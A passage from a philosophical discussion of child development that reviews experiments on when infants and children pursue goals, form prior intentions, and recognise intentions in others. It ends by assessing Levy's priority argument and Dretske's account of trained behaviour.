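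In the 1980s and 1990s Peter Willatts studied this change experimentally. He placed a toy out of the baby's reach, on the far end of a cloth she could grasp. A baby who plays with the cloth may drag the toy towards her by accident, so Willatts checked whether she kept her eyes on the toy, pulled the cloth without stopping to play with it, and took the toy when it arrived. At 6 months most successes looked accidental, but by 8 months babies were often pulling the cloth to get the toy. When he tested 9-month-olds with the toy *beside* the cloth, they were less likely to pull.

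Reinforcement might explain some of this too. A baby who has pulled at a few blankets may have learned to pull whenever she sees a toy lying on one, without thinking of the pull as a means to anything. The comparison with the toy beside the cloth doesn't rule this out, because the sight of a toy on a cloth could trigger the pull. Laurent's matchbox is better evidence on this point, since he seems to have combined two familiar acts in a situation he had not mastered before, but it is a father's report about one child. When babies show means-end behaviour across many such situations, it becomes difficult to explain as a collection of separately trained responses. The evidence therefore favours the view that, from about 8 months, a child's behaviour can be purposive and depend on a goal she already has, though it doesn't show that she thinks of herself as pursuing that goal.

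This seems to conflict with the button experiment, which children failed at 14 and 19 months. But the baby can see the toy while pulling the cloth, whereas the children in the button experiment had to remember what the button produced and how much they wanted that outcome. Children might be able to pursue a visible goal a year or more before they can pursue one they have to remember.

If Anna was a year old when her father first lifted her hand to wave, she had probably been pulling things towards her on purpose for months. Her wave could still have started as a habit, but she would have been acting on purpose before she learned it.

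## How children come to form and report their own intentions

Anna says that she is going to wave before she does it, but children often describe an action only during or after it. A small child draws first and then decides what the drawing is. When she is slightly older, she names it halfway through, and eventually she says what she is going to draw before she starts. Vygotsky, in *Thinking and Speaking*, treats this sequence as well known, and holds that children's talk about their other activities also moves towards the beginning of the activity.

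A two-year-old who calls her finished scribble "cat" may have wanted only to make marks, and then seen a cat in them as people see faces in clouds. She might also have set out to draw a cat without saying so. Naming a drawing only after finishing it therefore doesn't show that the youngest children draw without intending to draw anything in particular. The same doubt affects most of the evidence about children's own intentions.

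### Talking before acting

Piaget noticed that young children often talk without caring whether anyone is listening. He called this egocentric speech, and it made up 44 to 47 per cent of the talk he recorded from children in their seventh year. He thought it had no useful function and died out around school age.

Vygotsky suspected that egocentric speech helped children to solve problems, so he put obstacles in their way. A child who was about to draw would find that the paper or the pencil she needed was missing. The share of egocentric speech then almost doubled. One child asked where the blue pencil was, then decided to use the red one and wet it so that it would look blue. Older children in the same difficulty often said nothing while they worked out what to do, but when Vygotsky asked what they had been thinking, their answers resembled the younger children's talk. He concluded that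 egocentric speech becomes silent rather than dying out.

In Vygotsky's best example, a boy aged five and a half broke his pencil while drawing a streetcar. He pressed harder to finish a wheel, but left only a colourless line. He muttered "It's broken", picked up some watercolours and painted a streetcar damaged in an accident. His remark seems to have given him the idea for the new picture.

Vygotsky says that speech of this kind raises a child's acts "to the level of purposeful behavior". This is too strong if purposeful behaviour includes everything a child does to reach a goal, because 8-month-old babies already pull cloths to get toys. The boy was trying to finish a wheel before he said anything, so speech changed what he intended to draw but didn't give him his first intention.

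Vygotsky (1978), in *Mind in Society*, also describes an experiment by his colleague R. E. Levina, in which a girl of four and a half tried to get a sweet from a cupboard using a stool and a stick. At first she felt along the shelf without talking. Then she said that she could reach it from another stool, and fetched one. When that failed, she said, "I could use the stick", and used it to knock the sweet. These remarks come before the actions and contain "I", so they are at least close to Castañeda's "I shall". When Levina tried to stop children from talking during such tasks, they either kept talking or froze. Vygotsky took this to show that children needed speech to act, but a child might also freeze because an adult she doesn't know has told her to be quiet.

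Duncan and Pratt (1997) describe Vygotsky's prediction that children's talk will shift from commenting on an action or its result to preceding and guiding the action. But talk that comes before an action might not guide it, since a child could plan silently and then announce her plan.

In a 2010 study, Jane Lidstone, Elizabeth Meins and Charles Fernyhough tested whether speech helps children plan. Children aged 7 to 10 solved puzzles that involved moving balls between pegs. In one condition they kept repeating a word, which makes it hard to talk to oneself aloud or silently. In another they did a second task that needed no words. With the usual procedure, repeating a word made no difference, perhaps because the children weren't planning. When the researchers made them plan ahead, the children did worse while repeating the word. This is good evidence that schoolchildren use speech to plan.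 It doesn't show that children who can't yet talk have no intentions, since people can come to rely on a tool for something they could already do, though less well, without it.

### Intending now to act later

Vygotsky thought that speech frees children from whatever is in front of them, so they can have intentions "postponed in time". These are prior intentions, and the natural way to look for them is to see whether a child later does what she decided to do.

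In 1983 Susan Somerville, Henry Wellman and Joan Cultice had parents ask children aged 2 to 4 to remind them to do various things. When the wait was short and the child cared about the task, as with buying sweets, even the 2-year-olds gave the reminder about 80 per cent of the time. But a child who wants sweets may want them again when she sees the shop, and so give the reminder without having held on to an intention.

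A later experiment by Lia Kvavilashvili and colleagues avoids much of this difficulty. Children aged 4, 5 and 7 named pictures for a toy mole and had to hide any picture of an animal, because animals frightened the mole. The children had no desire of their own to hide pictures, so seeing an animal could not have revived one. Many of the 4-year-olds still remembered to do it. The children did better when the animal was at the end of a pile than when they had to interrupt their naming to hide it.

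Some children can probably keep a prior intention for a short time at age 2, and the evidence is better at age 4. These ages are only upper limits on when children start to form prior intentions, because a child who forgets to do something may still have intended to do it, just as an adult may intend to post a letter and then forget.

### Treating a child's movements as meant

Vygotsky held that each of the higher mental abilities, including planning, appears first between a child and someone else, and only later within the child. In one of his examples, a baby's failed reach becomes a gesture because the mother responds to it. The movement also becomes simpler, since it no longer has to work as a grasp.

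Vygotsky (1931), in *History of the Development of the Higher Mental Functions*, gives a similar account of the voice. A baby's sounds begin as part of her general emotional reaction and later become a way of making contact with the people around her.

If Vygotsky is right about pointing, the mother helps the baby form a new intention, which is to get *somebody else* to do something. But his account seems incomplete, because babies also point at aeroplanes and at dogs across the street, which they show no sign of wanting to hold.

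Bransen (2016), in *Learning to Act*, gives other people an even larger role. He argues that learning to act is mainly a matter of learning to take responsibility for what one does, and less a matter of learning to control one's body. In his example, a child follows a butterfly into a neighbour's garden and tramples his violets. The neighbour asks, "What are you doing?" At first, she may understand only that he is blaming her for something. A child who has learned a little more can offer her own description, that she was following the butterfly. If the neighbour frowns, she may be able to defend this description even though he sees the matter differently. Finally, the two might agree that she stepped on his violets, but was only following the butterfly and hadn't noticed she was in his garden. Bransen thinks that children acquire these abilities in this order, and that with the last a child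 can take full responsibility for her action under the agreed description.

Most children practise with people kinder than the neighbour, such as parents, who tend to describe a baby's clumsy movements as if they were the actions of a capable and reasonable person. Bransen thinks parents are right to do so. When a toddler says "ca" and her mother asks whether she means "cat", the toddler nods happily. Bransen argues that by nodding she takes responsibility for having said "cat", which gives her a reason to learn to pronounce it. Responsibility can therefore develop while a child is still gaining control of her body.

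Bransen also claims, more surprisingly, that what a child was doing can depend on what happens afterwards. He compares actions to an author's *first* publication, which is the first only if there is a second. On his view, if something interrupts the conversation about the violets, it remains unclear whether the child was acting at all. This is hard to believe. Even if the neighbour's telephone rings before the child can answer, she was still following the butterfly. If she had said so, her answer would have been true because of what she had been doing before he spoke. The claim is more plausible about the toddler, who may have had nothing as definite as "cat" in mind until her mother suggested it. Bransen's account is best read as explaining how children become able to answer for their actions, including how they learn to answer Anscombe's question "Why?", though a child could do many things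 on purpose before she learned that.

### Feeling an action and seeing one

To think of herself as someone who waves, Anna has to connect her own waving with other people's. In 1996 the psychologists John Barresi and Chris Moore pointed out how difficult this should be. When Anna waves, she feels her arm move and sees her grandmother, but she sees little of herself. When her father waves, she sees his arm and face but feels nothing. They called what she gets from her own waving first-person information, and what she gets from his third-person information. The two are so different that a baby has no obvious reason to think they are about the same kind of thing.

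Barresi and Moore thought that children connect how an action feels with how it looks by doing things together with other people. If Anna and her father both wave at her grandmother, Anna can feel her own wave while she sees his, and both waves have the same target. Babies begin to share activities in this way towards the end of their first year. During the second year, according to Barresi and Moore, children start to imagine whichever kind of information is missing. A child can then picture how she looks from the outside, which may be why toddlers begin to recognise themselves in mirrors at about this age. She can compare how she sees something now with how somebody else sees it, or with how she used to see it, only from about age 4.

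On this theory, children learn about their own intentions and other people's together, rather than starting with a clear view of their own and then working out that other people have them too. The theory therefore predicts that young children will make similar mistakes about both. A baby could still have intentions before she learns about them, because first-person information may be enough to guide her arm, as it is when Perry reaches for his beer.

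### Asking children what they meant

In 1980, Shultz, Wells and Sarda asked children about mistakes they had just made. The children wore lenses that shifted everything they saw sideways, so they reached for one object and touched another. Phillips, Baron-Cohen and Rutter (1998) report in *Understanding Intention in normal development and in autism* that even children aged 3 and 4 said they had not meant to touch the second object.

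This looks like knowledge of their own intentions, but the children could have given the same answer by noticing that they hadn't got what they wanted. Wanting something is different from intending to do something. A gift of carrots will satisfy a woman who wants carrots, but it won't fulfil an intention to grow them.

Phillips and colleagues tried to separate the two with a rigged shooting game. A child chose one of six coloured cans and fired at it, and the experimenter secretly controlled which can fell. Some cans held sweets or raisins and others were empty, so a child could hit her target and get nothing, or miss it and win a prize. After each shot, the experimenter asked which of two colours she had meant to shoot. There were 23 children in each age group, with average ages of about four and a half and five and a half. Converting their average scores into error rates gives the following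 results, where a child who guessed would be wrong half the time:

| Result of the shot | Errors at 4 | Errors at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the chosen can, prize | 3% | 1% |
| Hit the chosen can, no prize | 29% | 7% |
| Hit another can, prize | 16% | 6% |
| Hit another can, no prize | 14% | 1% |

When 4-year-olds hit the wrong can, they said they had meant to hit it hardly more often if it held a prize than if it was empty. If they had been confusing what they meant with what they wanted, the prize should have led many of them to make this mistake. They made most of their mistakes when they hit the right can and found it empty. Phillips and colleagues suggest that some of them named the other colour because they hoped the experimenter would give them that can. This seems likely, because a card showing the colour they had chosen was in front of them the whole time. The card also makes the correct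 answers less impressive, since a child could simply have read the colour off it.

Children can't tell whether they meant a knee-jerk reflex by matching the result to a wish, because they weren't trying to do anything. Shultz and his colleagues found that children under about 5 tended to say they had meant to move the leg. Williams and Happé (2010), in *Representing intentions in self and other*, repeated the test with 32 young children, and 15 (47 per cent) said they had meant to move it.

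Lang and Perner found in 2002 that children who got the knee-jerk question right also tended to understand that a person can believe something untrue (false belief). The connection held after they allowed for age and verbal ability. They took it as evidence that children need a general understanding of mental states to recognise that a movement was unintentional. Williams and Happé found a weaker connection. Children who could remember their own earlier false belief about what was in a box did better on the knee-jerk question, but the connection was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for verbal ability. Understanding false belief is also not enough for a child to recognise intention. In the shooting game, 14 of the 17 four-year-olds who passed the false-belief tests failed the test of intention.

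A simpler explanation of the errors about the knee-jerk reflex is that small children tend to say yes. A child who doesn't quite understand the experimenter's question, "Did you mean to move your leg?", may just agree. The children gave 17 right answers and 15 wrong ones, about what they would have got by guessing.

The experiments in *Children's developing understanding of differences between their own intentional action* come closest to Anna's first waving lesson. Either the child moved her own arm to bring about a result, or the experimenter moved it for her. Children aged 3 and 4 could say correctly whether they had made the movement themselves, but they found it hard to deny that they had intended the result, even when the experimenter had moved their arm. They succeeded consistently only when they had brought about one of two results and had to say which one they had intended. If Anna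 could have answered questions while her father was moving her hand, she might have said that he was moving it and that she meant to wave.

James Russell and his colleagues found that the wording of the question matters too. As Williams and Happé describe the experiment, a child set out to finish a drawing of a boy by adding his missing ear. The child didn't notice a transparent sheet on top showing a cup without a handle, and the ear she drew became the cup's handle. When the experimenter separated the sheets, 4-year-olds were better than 3-year-olds at saying what they had *meant* to draw, but the 3-year-olds were as good as the 4-year-olds at saying what they had *thought* they were drawing. The results were the same when a glove puppet made the mistake, as Barresi and Moore would expect. Some of the pictures were poorly chosen, though, because a child who meant to draw smoke coming from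 a house and found it coming from a boat may not have felt she had made a mistake.

### Late intentions or late reports

These results are compatible with two views. Children might start to have first-person intentions only when they learn to talk about their actions, partly because adults have been treating those actions as intentional. Or they might have such intentions much earlier and only later learn to report them.

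The second view is better for children of 3 and 4. They typically err by claiming an intention they didn't have, as with the knee-jerk, and a child who wrongly says she meant to kick may still intend to do other things. In the drawing experiment, the 3-year-olds could say what they thought they were drawing, so they evidently knew what they had been trying to draw, but they had trouble with the question about what they meant. If 2-year-olds can remember to give a reminder later, children probably form at least some prior intentions well before they can reliably answer such questions, at about 5.

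There is much less reason to accept the second view of children in their first year. Babies pursue goals, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they think of themselves as the ones who are to reach them. Success after a delay doesn't require that thought either. Because the memory is Anna's, she will be the one who hides the animals even if she remembers only "hide the animals".

A better test would use an instruction that a child could follow only by recognising that it was about her. Anna's father might show her a photograph of herself beside a cup and one of Ben beside a spoon, and explain that each child will fetch the thing in their picture after lunch. If Anna later fetches the cup and leaves the spoon for Ben, she has probably connected the girl in the picture with herself, the one who is about to act. A child who can recognise herself in a mirror might manage this towards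 the end of her second year, months after she started waving at visitors but long before she could reliably say what she had meant to do.

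## Whether children understand acting before they understand intending

A child can see her grandmother reach for the biscuit tin, but she can't see an intention to have a biscuit with the next cup of tea. It would therefore be unsurprising if children learned to recognise intentional actions before intentions. *The Priority of Intentional Action* defends the view that they do, using experiments on babies. Levy concludes from this order of learning that acting intentionally is also conceptually prior to intending, so that nobody could recognise intentions without being able to recognise intentional actions. If this is right, the standard account has the two concepts backwards, because it explains acting intentionally in terms of intending.

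### Knowledge before belief

The argument is modelled on one that Jennifer Nagel published in 2013. Many philosophers have analysed knowledge as true belief that meets some further conditions. If people recognised knowledge by first recognising a belief and then checking the other conditions, a child could not recognise knowledge until she could recognise belief. Nagel argued that children learn to recognise knowledge first. In one study she cites, 39 per cent of 3-year-olds could reliably distinguish knowledge from ignorance, but only 6 per cent could reliably answer questions about a false belief. By age 5 the figures were 88 and 76 per cent.

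Levy reviews several objections to the claim that children understand knowledge before belief. A child can answer the question about knowledge with a yes or no, but to say where someone will look for hidden chocolate, she must set aside her own knowledge of where it is. She might also answer the knowledge question by judging who is likely to succeed. And in a well-known looking experiment, 15-month-old infants seemed to expect a person to search where she wrongly believed an object to be. Nagel could say that these infants don't understand belief, but then it would be hard to use similar evidence to argue that children understand knowledge. Butterfill added that even if children recognise knowledge first, their later concept of knowledge might still be built from the concept of belief.

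Levy tries to meet all of these objections in an argument with four premises:

1. If children grasp acting intentionally before they grasp intending, then acting intentionally is the prior concept, unless neither concept is prior or the concepts change radically as children grow up.
2. Children do grasp acting intentionally first.
3. The concepts do not change radically.
4. It is not plausible that neither concept is prior.

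Levy uses "intending" to mean having a plan-like mental state of the kind Bratman describes, not just having a goal. He concentrates on prior intentions. Most of the experimental evidence bears on the second premise.

### Reaching, chasing and jumping

In Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment, a baby watches a hand reach onto a small stage and grasp one of two toys, such as a ball next to a teddy bear. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* explains that the experimenters repeat this until the baby habituates, meaning that her looking time falls to a preset level. They then swap the toys, and the hand reaches either to the new place for the ball or to the old place for the bear. Babies of 6 and 9 months looked longer when the hand grasped the bear, even though they had already seen that arm movement many times. They seem to have noticed which toy the hand was reaching for.

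Five-month-olds showed a weaker version of this effect. Nine-month-olds did not show it when they saw an object about the size of an arm touch the toy, and 6-month-olds did not show it when they saw a mechanical claw grasp the toy. In a second experiment, Woodward had the back of a hand drop onto the toy, and 6-month-olds did not show the effect then either.

Gergely Csibra and his colleagues used moving shapes instead of hands. In one of their films, a small ball passes through a gap in a barrier, and a larger ball that doesn't fit through the gap follows by going round. The film stops before the large ball catches up. Babies then see the small ball stop, and the large one either touches it or rolls past. They looked longer when it rolled past, as if they had expected a catch. Laura Wagner and Susan Carey followed this up in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*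 (2005). They tested 20 infants with the chase and 23 with a film that did not begin with a chase, to check that babies didn't simply prefer one of the endings.

In another film, a ball seems to jump as it passes behind a screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, 12-month-olds looked longer if there was nothing there to jump over. Csibra and György Gergely explain such results with what they call the teleological stance. A baby who takes this stance expects a movement to reach its end result efficiently, given the obstacles in the way, and doesn't need to think about anyone's mind to do so.

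Babies may start to understand actions very early. Liu (2019) found that 3-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things properly, look longer at an inefficient reach if the person's hand causes a change in the object.

Levy accepts that recognising a goal is not enough for recognising an intentional action, since sunflowers and missiles have goals too. But babies also seem to recognise agents, by signs such as moving without a push and making other things move on contact. In an experiment by Saxe and colleagues, a beanbag flew onto a puppet stage from a hidden source. Babies looked longer if a hand then appeared where the beanbag had landed rather than where it had come from, but they showed no such expectation about a toy train. Applin and Kibbe (2019) cite studies in which 3-month-olds attributed goals to self-propelled, non-human agents, and others in which infants did not attribute goals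 to objects that weren't agents. Levy concludes that by about six months of age babies can represent goal-directed behaviour by an agent, and that this is a rough concept of acting intentionally.

### Reaches that fail

Levy uses failed actions to find out when children first understand intending. A baby who sees a hand grasp a ball can tell the goal from the result, but if the hand misses, she has to work out what the person was trying to do.

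Andrew Meltzoff introduced this kind of test in 1995. Children of 18 months watched an adult either pull an object apart or try to and fail. When they got the object, they were as likely to pull it apart after the failure as after the success. Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023) note in *The pupil collaboration* that the children did not finish the act when a mechanical device made the failed attempt. This counts against the explanation that they simply discovered from the adult's tugging that the object came apart.

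Francesca Bellagamba and Michael Tomasello got the same result with 18-month-olds, but 12-month-olds copied only the acts they had seen succeed. In another experiment, children aged 14 to 18 months watched an adult do two things, saying "There!" after one and "Oops!" after the other. The children mostly copied the one followed by "There!" These results suggest that children begin to recognise intentions soon after their first birthday. However, the tasks require the child to act, and a 12-month-old might see what the adult was trying to do without being able to organise the act herself.

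Brandone and Wellman (2008), in *You can't always get what you want*, avoided this difficulty by measuring how long babies looked. The babies watched a man reach over a barrier for a ball, moving his arm in an arc. Some saw him get the ball every time, and others saw him miss every time. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the man got the ball in two ways, by reaching straight for it or by moving his arm in the same arc as before.

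After seeing successful reaches, babies of 8, 10 and 12 months looked longer at the pointless arc than at the direct reach. They had apparently understood the earlier reaches as attempts to get the ball, and so expected the man to reach directly once the path was open. After seeing failed reaches, the 10- and 12-month-olds still looked longer at the arc, but the 8-month-olds looked equally long at both. This is the best evidence for the second premise, because similar babies saw almost the same film, and the age at which they showed this expectation differed only with whether the earlier reaches succeeded.

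In *Infants' goal anticipation during failed and successful reaching actions*, Brandone, Horwitz and colleagues later used eye tracking to test whether babies look at the ball before the hand gets there. They showed 56 infants, aged 8 and 10 months, and 25 adults either the successful or the failed reach ten times. In the failed reach, the hand stopped about 2 centimetres short of the ball on the screen. The 10-month-olds and the adults looked ahead to the ball even when the man kept missing, and they adjusted their predictions as the failures continued. The 8-month-olds looked ahead only if they had seen him succeed.

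### Attempts to repeat the results

Psychologists have repeated Woodward's experiment many times with variations, but some recent attempts have failed. Sirois and colleagues tested thirty 9-month-olds in Canada and France. In Woodward's test, the bear is always in the familiar place and the ball in the new one, so they added the two missing combinations, in which the hand takes the familiar toy from the familiar place or the new toy from the new place. They also started the hand between the toys instead of at one side.

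If babies care about the goal, they should look longer whenever the hand takes the new toy. Leaving out five infants who had needed the maximum number of habituation trials, the average looking times were:

| Toy the hand took | Familiar path | New path |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar toy | 5.5 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| New toy | 5.7 seconds | 5.8 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Looking times varied so much between babies, with standard deviations of more than 3 seconds, that a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect. Another 32 babies started the session but cried, did not finish or could not be tracked. The eye movements were more informative, because in the first second the babies tended to look towards where the hand had gone during habituation, whichever toy was now there.

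The researchers had also measured the babies' pupils, which widen with mental effort, and gave this part of the data to seven teams to analyse. Two teams found nothing significant, and the other five disagreed about what they had found. In *Goals and Targets*, Butterfill (2021) treats it as a puzzle that looking times, pupils and anticipatory glances sometimes give different results about babies' sensitivity to goals. These differences may partly come from the babies themselves, but the seven teams' results suggest that they also partly come from how researchers analyse the data.

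Larger studies have also failed to repeat earlier results. A 2012 experiment found that 11-month-olds looked ahead to the toy a hand had previously chosen, even after the toy moved. According to Sirois and colleagues, a 2019 study in several laboratories directly repeated this experiment but did not get the same result, and infants seemed to anticipate the path of an action rather than its goal. The largest project of this kind tested a different claim, that infants prefer characters who help others. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports on 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories, 567 of whom were in the final analysis. They watched one character help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and then chose between the two. Just under half chose the helper, about what one would expect by chance. This doesn't refute the research on goals, because a baby might understand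 that the climber wants to get up the hill and not care who helps. But the preference for helpers had been a celebrated finding, and the failure to repeat it shows that even a series of small studies can be unreliable.

None of these projects repeats Brandone and Wellman's comparison of successful and failed reaches, which the second premise depends on most. The premise would be much more secure if several laboratories found the same difference between 8- and 10-month-olds in a few hundred babies.

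### What the babies might be representing

Long looks are also difficult to interpret. Researchers usually assume that a habituated baby looks longer at what she finds new or surprising, but babies sometimes prefer what is familiar, and *ManyBabies 5*, the plan for a large study of these preferences, describes their causes as poorly understood. Habituation shows that the baby has had enough of the original film, but not what she finds new about the next one.

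On the simplest interpretation, babies have learned regularities about how things move and don't think about goals. They might expect, for example, that a hand will keep grasping whatever it has been grasping. Heyes proposes an explanation of this kind for more than 20 experiments on false belief, arguing that new colours, shapes and movements attract babies.

Levy replies that such an account needs a different rule for nearly every experiment, with one for hands and the toys they grasp, another for the jumping ball and another for the chase. A 6-month-old baby has had few chances to learn rules about shapes that move along odd paths. Supporters also tend to find the rule only after seeing the result, so they predict very little.

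The last two objections are good, but the number of rules matters less than Levy supposes, because a single learning process can produce many expectations. The Bush-Mosteller rule, for example, is one line long but could give a child a hundred different habits. Sirois and colleagues describe a computer model from 2021 that learned the statistics of events and came to anticipate the goals of actions without a built-in mechanism for representing goals. To compete with the teleological stance, such a model would have to handle the unfamiliar films as well as the familiar ones.

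The most generous interpretation is that babies have the basic concepts of belief, desire and intention by about 6 months. This is just as awkward for Levy, because babies would then understand intending as early as they understand acting. Levy therefore needs something in between, and finds it in the teleological stance and in the minimal theory of mind that Butterfill and Ian Apperly proposed in 2013. On their theory, a baby treats movements as having goals, roughly as hearts have functions, without attributing any intention. The baby can keep track of what people are doing much as someone can avoid poisonous food by its smell without having any idea of poison.

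I think the comparison with avoiding foul-smelling food causes trouble for the argument. If avoiding such food doesn't require the concept of poison, then picking out intentional actions by their typical signs doesn't require the concept of an intentional action. Butterfill and Apperly similarly hold that a minimal theory represents goal-directed behaviour, and that representing intentional action as such also requires representing intentions, or beliefs and desires. Levy answers that a baby who also represents agents has a good enough approximation, which will go wrong only in far-fetched cases such as a sleepwalker making tea.

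But the signs by which babies recognise agents also fit other things. A heat-seeking missile moves by itself, takes an efficient path and has an obvious effect on what it hits, so a baby who relied on these signs would presumably count it as an agent. Trained behaviour is another problem, and a realistic one. Ben's habitual wave comes from an agent and occurs because it has tended to bring smiles. If babies' concept covers his wave as well as Anna's, we can't use it to decide whether both children are waving on purpose. Levy can fairly say that a rough concept is still a concept, since children who call whales fish have some idea of a fish. However, these babies' concept seems closer to one of purposive behaviour than to one of intentional action.

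### Is the difference in age real?

Even if babies recognise intentional actions, the second premise also requires them to recognise intentions later. Other experiments have found sensitivity to unsuccessful acts earlier than 10 months. In *Unwilling versus unable*, an adult did not give a baby a toy, either because she was teasing or because she had dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when she was teasing, although the result was the same, while 6-month-olds showed no difference. Brandone and colleagues mention a later study that extended the effect to 6 months, which is hardly later than the age at which babies first passed Woodward's test.

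The film of the chase raises a further difficulty because it stops before the large ball has caught anything. A baby who expects a catch has worked out a goal that she hasn't seen anyone achieve, so by the test of failed actions she should count as understanding an intention. Yet Levy uses the chase as evidence that babies understand intentional action. An unfinished action is different from a failed one, but in both cases the baby has to look beyond the visible result.

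The 8-month-olds may also have failed because their task was harder. Babies who saw the man holding the ball needed only to remember how the reach ended, while those who saw him miss had to use other clues, such as his glance at the ball beforehand and his disappointed face afterwards. A baby might have the concept of intending and still miss these clues, just as an adult who knows what a bluff is may fail to notice one. A similar objection is that Nagel's 3-year-olds were asked an easier question about knowledge than about belief.

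Understanding a failed reach does not seem to require the concept of a plan-like state. A heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping, and a baby could understand a failed reach in the same way, as a movement whose function is to get the ball. Brozzo thinks, in *Ascribing Proto-Intentions*, that some of this evidence, including the experiment with the teasing adult, calls for a mental state simpler than an intention. An intention should fit with everything else the person intends and believes, whereas a proto-intention has to do so only within a particular context. If babies understand actions by attributing proto-intentions, understanding action already includes understanding a simple kind of intending, and neither comes first.

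A better test for intentions in Bratman's sense would be whether a child understands that someone means to do something she has not started doing. Children can answer some questions about other people's intentions at 2 or 3, but they have trouble judging their own for longer. If babies grasp intentional action at 6 months, the difference in age is much larger than Levy claims. But some of the difference will come from the tests, because babies are tested on where they look and children on what they can say. The second premise is therefore plausible for prior intentions, though the failed reaches do little to establish it.

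### From the order of learning to the order of concepts

Even if children understand acting intentionally before they understand intending, their early concept might later be replaced by another. For example, a toddler can pick out Granny long before she understands what a grandmother is. When she later learns that a grandmother is a parent's mother, she acquires a new concept built from the concepts of parent and mother.

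Levy offers three kinds of evidence that nothing like this happens with intentional action. First, adults react to moving shapes much as babies do. When Wagner and Carey asked adults to describe films like that of the chase, they used the language of intention for 75 per cent of the films in which babies had attributed goals, and for 13 per cent of the others. Second, adults often explain actions without mentioning anyone's mind, saying for example that a baker gets up at three to have the bread ready by seven. Third, babies' performance predicts how they do years later. In one study, 6-month-olds who did well on a version of Woodward's test tended to understand false beliefs better at age 4. In another, children who had understood goals at 7 and 18 months were more likely at age 5 to judge that someone who caused harm by accident had meant well.

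This evidence suggests that the early ability persists and helps children with what they learn later. It gives weaker support to the claim that adults have the same concept as babies. As Levy points out, adults who say that one ball is chasing another know that this is false. They must therefore have another way of judging what really acts on purpose, which they trust over the impression they share with babies and which may well involve intentions. The correlations don't establish that the concept is the same either, because abilities can be correlated even when the later one requires new concepts. Children who are good at counting, for example, tend to be good at algebra, which requires concepts that counting does not.

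The fourth premise rules out the possibility that neither concept is prior. Levy considers two versions of this possibility. If each concept depended on the other, children would have to acquire them together, which contradicts the second premise. If the two were unrelated, it would be a mystery why we use such similar words for them, and Anscombe and Bratman both take a connection to be obvious.

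Both replies are reasonable, but there is a third possibility. The two concepts might both develop from the concept of a goal. Children could form the concept of acting intentionally by learning to exclude accidents, habits and missiles, and the concept of intending by learning that people can have a goal before they do anything about it. The concepts would then be closely connected without either being built from the other. This fits the experiments at least as well as Levy's view does, since goals are all that the youngest babies clearly seem to notice.

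Levy also suggests why children would understand acting before intending. A child who wants to learn how to do something gains more from watching people who do it than from watching people who only intend to. This seems right, and it may explain why babies find successful actions easier to follow. But it gives babies a reason to notice what works, and they could do that without distinguishing intentional successes from others.

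### Other people's actions and the child's own

The babies in these experiments are watching someone else, so even if every premise of the argument were true, it would show only the order in which children come to *recognise* actions and intentions. A child can have intentions before she recognises any, so the order claim, that trained activity comes before intentions in a child's own life, would still need separate evidence. The ages don't support that claim either. If 10-month-olds do recognise intentions in a man's failed reaches, Anna could probably recognise some of her father's intentions before he first lifted her hand to wave, at around her first birthday.

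A few experiments do connect babies' own actions with how they see other people's. Jessica Sommerville and her colleagues gave 3-month-olds sticky mittens, which let them pick up toys before they could grasp. Afterwards the babies passed a version of Woodward's test. But Liu points out that babies trained this way attributed a goal to another person only if she wore the same mittens and touched the same toys, so they may not have learned a general concept of a goal.

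*Shifting goals* describes a similar experiment with 10-month-olds, who learned to use a cane to pull in a toy they couldn't reach. They then watched someone else use a cane, and looked longer when that person went after a new toy than when she used a new cane. Babies who had only watched the cane in use, or had no experience with it, showed no consistent pattern. The trained babies therefore seem to have learned from practice what canes are for. Practice didn't have to give them their first goal, because a baby straining to reach a toy wants it before anyone hands her a cane.

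## Whether trained purposive behaviour is intentional action

Anna's wave is a harder case than a baby using a cane to get a toy, because her father taught her the movement and she learned from her family's smiles to make it when she sees a coat. The status claim is that she still waves on purpose.

Whether a trained behaviour is intentional action may change as the behaviour develops. Suppose Anna's wave goes through three stages. At 13 months it is a shaped response, a habit like her cousin Ben's. By the age of 2 it is sensitive to its outcome. At 3 she says that she is going to wave to her grandmother, and half an hour later she does.

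### Dretske on how learning supplies a reason

Fred Dretske's theory implies that even the shaped response has a reason. Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that Dretske was trying to remove a worry about reasons in general. When Anna's arm goes up, nerves and muscles presumably explain the movement completely, which seems to leave nothing for her reasons to explain. Dretske answered that nerves and muscles explain why her arm rose, while her reasons explain why she *raised* it, and that raising an arm is a process in which a state inside her causes the movement.

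Dretske distinguished between the triggering and structuring causes of such a process. In Ludwig's example, a thermostat turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is how somebody connected the wires, which explains why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. Dretske gives a similar example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, where moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. He thought that biological events trigger behaviour and that reasons are among its structuring causes.

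Applied to Anna's wave, the account has four steps:

1. Before the lessons, the sight of someone putting on a coat already produces some state in her brain, C. In the normal conditions of her home, C occurs only when someone is putting on a coat, so C indicates that someone is.
2. Waving brings smiles when someone is putting on a coat, and seldom at other times.
3. The smiles therefore strengthen the connection between C and the movement, until C causes her to wave. In Dretske's terms, learning recruits C to cause the movement because of what C indicates.
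4. C now has the *function* of indicating a coat, so it can go wrong. If her father shakes out a blanket and C occurs, C misrepresents the blanket as a coat. For Dretske, a state that controls behaviour in this way, and can misrepresent things, is a belief.

He identified her desire for smiles with the tendency of smiles to strengthen such connections. So Anna waves because she believes someone is putting on a coat and because she wants a smile. A blink has no such explanation, because she did not learn to blink.

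This sounds like Davidson's original version of the standard story, but it leaves out one of his requirements, the belief that the action will serve the desire. Anna would have to believe that waving gets smiles, but the belief in Dretske's account is only about the coat. Ben has that belief too, and he keeps waving when smiles no longer appeal to him. His old liking for smiles explains how he got the habit, but a liking he no longer has can hardly be his reason for waving today.

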